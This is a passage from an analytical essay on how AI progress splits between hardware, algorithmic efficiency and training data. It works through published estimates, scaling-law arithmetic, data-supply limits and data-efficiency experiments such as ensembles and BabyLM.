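Hardware's lead depends on the figure for algorithms, which is the least certain of the three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used benchmark stitching across 179 models and 38 benchmarks to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Genewein and colleagues give the result as about sixfold a year. If the rate is sixfold rather than threefold, algorithms supply about 58 per cent of the growth and hardware 42 per cent.

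The table shows the same calculation for a wider range of estimates. The first column of percentages uses Genewein and colleagues' figure for growth in physical compute, and the second uses Epoch AI's more recent one.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the estimate | Algorithms' share if compute grows 3.75× a year | Algorithms' share if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
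| 2× | Low end of Anson Ho's range | 34% | 30% |
| 3× | Genewein and colleagues | 45% | 41% |
| 4× | Dario Amodei's guess | 51% | 46% |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 58% | 53% |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess | 64% | 59% |
| 50× | High end of Anson Ho's range | 75% | 71% |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes the guess by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, alongside two published estimates of about threefold a year. Ho's own figures, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), include the later stages of training, which most other estimates largely leave out.

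Irpan's 80 per cent share for compute looks too high by this measure. If physical compute grows by a factor of 3.75 a year, an 80–20 split means algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.4 a year, below every estimate in the table. His earlier 65–35 split would mean a factor of about 2, which is at the bottom of Ho's range.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Nearly all of these figures come from analyzing models after their release. According to Epoch AI, researchers do this in two ways. The first is to choose a level of performance and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it fell. Few models have both a known training compute and a score on the same benchmark, so a couple of outliers can distort the result. One such fit implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of 30,000 a year.

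The second way is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and date. This uses more of the data but requires assumptions about how progress works. The model in a 2024 study led by Ho assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If developers with more compute also tend to have better methods, the fit can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. The economist Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting for this might reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, which Ho called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

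Ho still thinks a several-fold gain each year is plausible, partly because of comparisons between individual models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on the MMLU exam questions. He says this implies a 2- to 5-fold gain each year. But developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, so some of that gain may not carry over to real work.

Researchers would get better evidence by running old and new methods with the same amounts of compute, as described in the first section.

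### What old methods can do with modern training

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such an experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) to explain the main result of Ho's 2024 study. Ho's study found that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Genewein and colleagues attribute such gains largely to many small improvements that add up.

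To measure the small improvements, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, activation function, normalisation and representation of word order. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the compute.

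The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Adding other studies' estimates for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to about 76 times, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The researchers therefore tested whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a curve to each design:

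$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}.$$

The difference between the exponents matters more than it seems to. Suppose an LSTM with compute $C_L$ reaches the same loss as a transformer with compute $C_T$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$\frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C_T^{\,0.39},$$

so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues report an advantage of 7.9 times at a high loss and 29 times at a lower one. Most of the later improvements had no such effect. A transformer with several of its post-2017 components replaced by older ones had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's.

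The second change whose benefit grows with compute was the switch to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. If the Chinchilla formula is right, following that recommendation wastes only about a fifth of the compute in a small run of $10^{20}$ FLOP. At $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a developer following it would train a model with 24 trillion parameters on just 0.4 trillion tokens. The reducible loss would be 0.24, about twice the lowest achievable with that much compute, and a developer using Chinchilla's rule could match it with a hundredth of the compute.

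Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical large compute budget in 2023. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla's rule a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Transformers and Chinchilla's rule, the two changes that depend on compute, account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

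These large figures are extrapolations. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the 2023 compute budget is more than 10,000 times that of the runs used to fit the curves. When the researchers changed the gap between the curves' exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. An earlier version of the paper estimated a gain of more than 20,000 times by extrapolating to $10^{23}$ FLOP, an extrapolation Epoch AI considered very bold.

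Better settings for LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very few have studied how to scale LSTMs. But an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the transformer's advantage increases with scale, at least over the range researchers have tested. Nobody knows whether it had reached a factor of hundreds or thousands by 2023.

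### Why nobody can divide the credit exactly

Scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with compute, undermine the percentages at the start of this section. Suppose a new method has the same effect as using 10 times more compute in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP, and 1,000 times more in a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP. If a developer moves from the smaller run with the old method to the larger run with the new one, matching the result with the old method would take $10^{27}$ FLOP, so effective compute has grown by a factor of $10^7$.

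If the developer adopts the method first, the method contributes one of the seven factors of ten and the hardware contributes six. If the hardware comes first, it contributes four and the method contributes three. The method's share is therefore 14 or 43 per cent, depending on the order. Both counts are correct, and they differ because two of the seven factors require both the method and the hardware.

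The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) questions the constant factor of 2. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one study that puts the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at 7 times for $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that puts it at 20 times for $10^{20}$ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute. If they are right, even more of the progress depends on large amounts of compute.

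Developers with little compute have gained much less from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20 times over ten years for budgets of about $10^{16}$ FLOP, less than the 32 times they credit to better chips. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought estimated that efficiency doubled about every 13 months with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and about every 7 months as compute grew along the path that leading developers took. Algorithmic progress would therefore have looked roughly half as fast without the growth in hardware.

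### How much came from data

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains from better training data as well as better methods. Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. Patel and Han then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per run. They couldn't use loss to compare models trained on different text, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

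Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so a developer could use the new training text with an old model and still get most of the benefit.

If the gains from data and recipes multiply, they improve efficiency by a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year. Data contributes a factor of about 1.5 a year, the same as the long-run improvement in compute per dollar, and recipes contribute 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. Under Genewein and colleagues' rates, algorithms account for 45 per cent of progress. If two-thirds of that share came from data, data would account for about 30 per cent of progress and other methods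 for about 15 per cent. Spending on hardware would then be the largest single contributor, followed by data.

But this ratio comes from small models, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large ones. Poor text crowds out useful material in a small model because its capacity is limited. A large model can absorb much more, so it may do better with a huge collection of uneven quality than with many passes over a small, excellent one. Leading developers also train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes losing data to heavy filtering an even bigger problem.

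Other researchers' results are mixed. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets but hurt once there was enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that compared web collections at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. Most of the older collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, but a new one's creators claimed a tenfold gain. Careful selection can therefore still help at a thousand times the compute Patel and Han used, though it's unclear whether it helps in the largest runs.

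The comparison may also undervalue work on models. Patel and Han point out that much of this work makes larger amounts of compute usable. Training a big model can fail because the updates to its parameters grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. Changes that prevent such failures may save hardly any operations in a small run that would have worked anyway. FlashAttention, for example, saves time and memory but not operations.

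Differences in starting point and scale help explain why the two studies' results differ. Gundlach and colleagues found that architecture accounted for most of the gain because they started with the LSTM and extrapolated to large budgets. Patel and Han started in 2019, when the transformer already existed, and measured gains at a small scale. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent improvement.

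Gains credited to data can also depend on hardware. UltraFineWeb, the kind of modern collection that Patel and Han describe, uses a trained classifier to choose text that should improve a model. Developers also train models on text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute, although the teacher had to be trained first. Much of the spending on data, however, pays for people. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had annual revenue of over $1 billion in 2025.

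### Whether algorithms can keep improving without more chips

The past doesn't settle what would happen if hardware stopped growing. Many forecasts assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency $A$ multiplied by training compute $T$, which implies that better algorithms can always replace missing chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme alternative in an appendix:

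$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T.$$

$C$ stands for capability. Suppose $T$ is 100, in suitable units. Improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving them further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to use them. If $T$ then rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. The tenfold increase in hardware multiplies capability by a hundred because it also makes the better algorithms useful.

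In this model, a developer with fixed hardware eventually stops making progress. This is the limiting case, and real algorithms probably lose value more gradually when compute is short. Cunningham and colleagues also object, reasonably, that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers kept building larger clusters. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well with small budgets, as many at universities already do. The history of algorithms would then be weak evidence of what researchers could find under a hardware limit.

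This question is central to the debate about a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the term refers to AI systems automating AI research and speeding up progress through better software alone. Whether that could happen depends partly on a ratio, usually written $r$:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}.$$

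In simple models, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Scale-dependent improvements can make the numerator of $r$ too large, because some of the measured efficiency gain came from using a new method with more compute than its inventors had.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but argues that it makes little difference. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. The old methods would need $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of extra hardware, it should test the new methods with only $10^{25}$ FLOP. They then match what the old methods could do with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

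The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with the LSTM covers a decade in which compute budgets grew far more. Davidson guesses that companies compare new methods with recent ones every few months, which would leave little of this error in their estimates. He doesn't know how they measure progress, and asks them to publish the figures needed to check this.

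His reply is about how efficient a method is once researchers have it. A defender of hardware can still argue that researchers need large experiments to find the method. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article by researchers at the University of Chicago, reports that the most important past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Small experiments can also mislead researchers. Kaplan's rule was based on small runs, and its error wasted a lot of compute only in much larger ones.

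The transformer is a less convincing example. Its 7.9-fold advantage appears at a loss that a transformer can reach with about $10^{15}$ FLOP, which one TPU v7 could perform in half a second at peak speed. Researchers today could therefore use very little compute to discover that transformers beat LSTMs, although they would be using settings that others worked out later. More care could also have prevented part of Kaplan's error, which later researchers traced to how the study counted parameters and scheduled training as well as to its small models.

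Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in the behavior of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used data from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor can replace research compute. A common way to describe this is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

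where $R$ is research output, $L$ is labor, $E$ is compute for experiments, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one replaces the other. The equal weights are only for illustration.

Suppose AI systems increase research labor a thousandfold while the chips stay the same. If $\sigma$ is 2, research output rises about 266-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it less than doubles, because most of the additional researchers have no chips to run experiments on.

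Whitfill and Wu's data can't distinguish between these situations. In their basic model, labor and compute are substitutes ($\sigma$ above 1). In the version that accounts for the growing size of the leading models, they are complements ($\sigma$ below 1). The second result makes sense if a convincing experiment has to use a model not much smaller than the leading ones. Each experiment then needs more compute as those models grow, so a fixed supply of chips allows fewer experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

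Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the rest went to experiments and other training. This supports Irpan's argument that hardware lets researchers try more ideas, and it means that some of the 45 per cent credited to algorithms depended on hardware. But it doesn't show how much slower the research would have been with half the chips, since companies with plenty of compute have less reason to save it.

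Having AI systems search for better algorithms hasn't removed the limit so far. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test in which research teams are randomly assigned different amounts of labor and compute and their results are compared, but they expect it to be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) likewise argues that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence.

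### What the lag of open models says about hardware

Developers of open models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Epoch AI has estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

If two developers use equally good methods and data, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor $g$ each year, a developer with $k$ times less hardware should trail by

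$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}.$$

With $g = 11.25$, a four-month lag corresponds to only 2.2 times less hardware. A developer with a tenth of the hardware should be about 11 months behind, and one with a hundredth almost two years behind. A four-month lag therefore means either that the leading open developers have nearly as much training compute as their closed rivals, or that something else makes up for the difference.

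Copying could make up for much of a follower's shortage of hardware. A follower knows that a capability is possible, can often read how someone achieved it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* suggests that open developers might compete through distillation and talent. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall 60-fold a year, much faster than the usual estimates. At that rate, a follower could make up for a tenfold shortage of hardware in under seven months. The data behind this estimate are limited because they leave out closed models whose training compute is not public.

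Benchmarks may also understate the lag, because a small developer can concentrate on popular tests and still be further behind on long or unusual tasks.

The short lag between closed and open models suggests that a large investment in chips gives a company only a brief lead. It is much weaker evidence that the world could have made the same progress with less hardware. If open developers keep up by learning from closed models, their low costs depend on compute that the closed developers have already used. The case against hardware would be stronger if open developers with far fewer chips regularly reached new capabilities first.

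## Learning from less data

People become generally intelligent with a tiny fraction of the text that any leading model needs. If a machine could learn as efficiently, developers would need far fewer training tokens and, by the formula $C \approx 6ND$, might also need far less compute.

### How much data people and models use

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, at 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years of 16-hour days at that rate come to 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens, but the difference hardly matters here. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as large as Patel's figure, and one of 200 trillion is a million times as large.

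This count covers only language. Adding the rest of Patel's sensory tokens would shrink the gap to between 100-fold and 10,000-fold, but he leaves them out because of his argument about blind and deaf people. The comparison also doesn't account for what each learner learns. A leading model learns many more languages and facts than any person, and some of its extra data goes toward learning them.

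Driving is a fairer comparison because both learners acquire the same skill. Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. The August 2025 Second Thoughts blog post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* allows for up to 100 hours and compares that with the millions of hours Waymo's cars have driven. By these figures, Waymo's cars have driven at least 10,000 times as many hours as a teenager practices.

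But a teenager has spent 16 years, or about 93,000 waking hours, learning how things move. Patel says the gap is still at least a thousandfold after counting those years, which would mean a self-driving car needs around 100 million hours of driving data. Tesla's billions of recorded miles could supply that, since 3 billion miles at 30 miles an hour take 100 million hours. However, a company may record much more driving than it needs, and it wants a car that is safer than a new teenage driver. The gap is probably large, but nobody has measured it carefully.

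### Whether evolution did the training

A common objection is that evolution trained the brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random parameters. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes and leading models at several terabytes. The genome is actually only about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters worth two bits each, and many of those letters concern the rest of the body. Even the whole genome, spread over $10^{14}$ synapses, would provide less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse. The strengths of most connections must therefore come from experience or chance.

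Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce. Second Thoughts guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions that evolution optimised, far more than go into designing a language model.

If this is right, a much better learning method can fit in a small file, which gives some hope of progress without more chips. But a small method can still be hard to find. For her highest anchor, Cotra estimated that evolution's search took about $10^{41}$ FLOP. Researchers can study brains and don't have to search by random mutation, but nobody knows how much computation those advantages would save.

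Evolution also doesn't explain why a pretrained model still needs so much data for each new skill, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. According to Patel, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and grading rules. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

### Whether a larger model would close the gap

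Larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, so perhaps a model 20 times as large would learn as efficiently as a person. The Chinchilla formula is one way to check this.

Take a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens at the best split of its compute. There, $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so the reducible loss is

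$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Now suppose the developer can use unlimited parameters. The size penalty disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, $D'$:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

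With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed to reach the same loss by a factor of $1.82^{3.57} \approx 8.5$. This factor is the same at every scale because the compute budget cancels out. At $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the best split of compute between parameters and data uses about 38 trillion tokens. Unlimited parameters would reduce that to 4.5 trillion, which is still over 22,000 times what a person takes in.

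Even that saving is out of reach in practice, because the last part of it costs so much:

| Training data for the same loss | Model size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| One quarter | 12× | 3.1× |
| One eighth | 12,000× | 1,500× |

A model 20 times as large, as in the comparison with the brain, would need about 4.5 times less data.

Many actual models could save more data, because they are far smaller than the best split between parameters and tokens would make them. The most extreme case that Patel and Han mention is a model with 100 times the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Its small size causes most of its reducible loss, so unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs about 200-fold. A developer who had used 100 trillion tokens could then manage with half a trillion, still about 2,500 times a person's supply.

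The derivation assumes that the two penalties add up, with the same exponents, even when a model is far too large for its data. It also depends heavily on $\beta$. If both exponents were 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 1,024, although Chinchilla's fitted exponents are far from 0.1. Equal loss is also an odd standard for comparing models with people, because a person may well be worse than a model at guessing the next token of a web page and still understand the page better.

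Most importantly, the formula describes transformers trained in a particular way. It gives good reason to doubt that larger versions of current models will match people, but it doesn't rule out a learner with different exponents. Patel himself concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

### How much text is left

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the stock of text on the internet at 200 to 500 trillion tokens, a range taken from a 2024 study by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute quadruples. By the Chinchilla formula, four times the compute calls for 2.1 times the tokens, so demand for tokens doubles in about a year, while the supply takes about 23 years to double.

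The largest training runs may have reached $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by now. The best split of that compute between model size and data would need about 380 trillion tokens by the formula, or about 115 trillion by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Leading developers are therefore either near the limit already or likely to reach it within about two years, unless they choose larger models or use other data.

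Most of this text is also low quality. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, only about 1 per cent of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Mohri and colleagues tested whether developers could train models on the text they now discard. They took random samples of Common Crawl and compared each with filtered versions. The smallest sample had 670 million tokens, and they tried five filters on it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 per cent. They trained models of various sizes until more training stopped helping or their budget ran out. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. From a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, a model can still learn that "Paris"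 and "France" are related.

Using poor text takes a lot of compute, though. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass through the smallest sample to beat a model trained on text from one standard filter, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the unfiltered version of a 240-trillion-token collection would become better than the filtered version at about $10^{30}$ FLOP. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute, and would cost about $440 billion at Nesov's chip prices. The estimate extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

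### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more from a limited supply of text is to train on it for more than one epoch, or full pass. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. For each size, they also trained models for a single epoch on different amounts of fresh text, to find how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as the repeated text.

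A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. After that, the value fell. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, at

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

epochs, where $D$ includes the repeats. This is about four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. Five epochs at that average value are worth three epochs of fresh text. If this holds for large models, repetition would triple the effective supply, which covers about a year and a half of growth in demand.

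Beyond that point, more compute can make a model worse. With 500 million distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula predicts the lowest loss from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Any larger model or longer run within the range they tested would raise the loss. The cause is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text that don't help it predict new text.

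Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that larger models overfit faster, so they added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of epochs, and $P$ measures how badly a training method overfits. With this term, adding parameters would eventually increase the loss whenever a model repeats its data, so the 8.5-fold saving looks optimistic for ordinary training.

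But $P$ depends on the training method. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Lovelace and colleagues reduced overfitting by about 70 per cent by using ten times the usual weight decay.

Developers who run short of good text can also use text of lower quality. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compared training on the top 1 per cent of a collection by quality with training on the next 9 per cent. After 30 billion tokens, the model trained on the smaller subset had seen the same text so many times that its loss was 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the model trained on the larger one.

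### Spending more compute on the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a person. With ordinary methods, extra epochs and extra parameters both eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75.

They then tuned the weight decay for each model size and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, performance kept improving with model size up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest they tried. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43, which ordinary training would need 2.29 times as much data to reach.

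Ensembles did better still. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models that start from different random parameters and read the text in different orders. One explanation is that each model learns different useful patterns. With unlimited models of unlimited size, the estimated loss is 3.17, or 5.17 times the data efficiency of ordinary training. That estimate comes from fitting curves to the results of other fitted curves, but five models of 1.4 billion parameters each achieved 3.75 times the data efficiency.

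Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, so the advantage may well persist at larger scales. But a fivefold improvement would reduce a 50,000-fold gap only to about 10,000-fold.

Kim and colleagues report a larger gain in mathematics. They trained eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, slightly better than a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens, which averaged 39.2 per cent. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But the single copy used an earlier study's settings, and they had improved the settings for their own models. Those improvements alone raised the score of one model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent, so part of the 17.5-fold gain comes from a weak baseline.

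### Text written by models

Developers can also train on synthetic data, meaning text that models write or rewrite. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The new model outperformed the first, even though the generated text added no information beyond the original 200 million tokens. They suggest that a model trained this way works like an ensemble of two models, so it makes better use of the same information. Mixing in real text matters because models can get worse when they train on their own output, as earlier researchers found.

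Reinforcement learning can add new information. Patel describes it as synthetic data generation in which a developer uses compute to find attempts that pass a check, then trains the model to produce more like them. The new information comes from the check. But the model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. If a trillion-parameter model solves a problem once in a million attempts and writes 10,000 tokens each time, a single success takes about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. This is why developers also pay experts to write examples.

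It isn't clear how far synthetic data can replace human text in pretraining. Patel and Han say that AI companies use it widely, but they didn't test whether adding it to a training set hurts the model. They warn that if its benefits are limited, pretraining progress will stall.

### What models learn from a human-sized amount of text

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to about as many words of text as a child might hear. For 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues) sets limits of 100 million words for one English track and 10 million for another, and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, a child would hear 100 million words in about eight and a half years of waking life, and 10 million in about ten months.

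The organisers also limit how many times a model can train on the same data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that extra epochs had improved scores in 2024, which favoured teams with more hardware. Since 2025, entrants in the English tracks can train for the equivalent of only ten epochs, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that they can still use as much compute per word as they like. Compute did not fully predict the 2025 results. The most effective entries changed the architecture or the training method, and the winners included a mixture-of-experts model and a diffusion model, which learns to restore corrupted text.

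In the latest results, models trained on 10 million words still learn language unevenly. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September. The team's own model, which an automated research system developed, came first with 42.25, and the best model from another team scored 41.80. These totals average nine different measures, so the separate scores are more informative. The ten listed models chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 67 to 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They scored 36 to 41 on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5, and 17 to 29 on keeping track of objects moved between boxes.

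These scores give little sign that researchers are close to matching human data efficiency. But they don't show that models learn less than children from the same number of words, because no ten-month-old could take the tests and children learn about objects mostly by handling them.

In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a large language model to summarise and translate the English training text for the multilingual track. This and two other changes raised their score by 11 points and put their model first when they submitted it. The synthetic data helped, but the model that produced it had learned from far more text than the competition allows. The gain is therefore better evidence for distillation than for learning from less data.

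### What better data efficiency would do to the demand for hardware

Suppose a new method needs $k$ times fewer tokens to reach a given loss but uses $c$ times as much compute on each distinct token. Its training compute is then $c/k$ times that of the old method, so better data efficiency raises the demand for chips if $c$ is larger than $k$ and lowers it if $c$ is smaller.

For ensembles, $c$ is much larger. If each of Kim and colleagues' five models made 16 passes through the text, as their rule of thumb suggests, training them took about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. A single model sized for 200 million tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would need $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. The ensemble therefore uses about 11,000 times as much compute, but it reduces the data needed by less than a factor of four compared with the best ordinary training. Training an ensemble with the same proportions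 on 10 trillion tokens would take over $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, more than Epoch's central estimate for the largest run in 2030. If developers run out of text and ensembles are the best remedy they have, hardware becomes more important.

A method with $k = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$ would have the opposite effect. It would match the $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP run with $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which a single TPU v7 could perform in about ten months at peak speed.

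The brain seems to combine a high $c$ with an even higher $k$. At Carlsmith's central estimate, it performs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the age of 18. Divided among 200 million tokens, that is nearly 500 times what the trillion-parameter model uses per training token. The total is still only about a hundredth of the $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP run. The estimate is very uncertain, and the brain uses much of this computation for seeing and moving, but it suggests that a learner could use far more computation on each sentence and still need less overall.

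Cheaper training might not reduce chip sales, because developers could train many more models, perhaps one for each customer. But access to chips would no longer determine who could build general AI.

### Whether poor data efficiency matters

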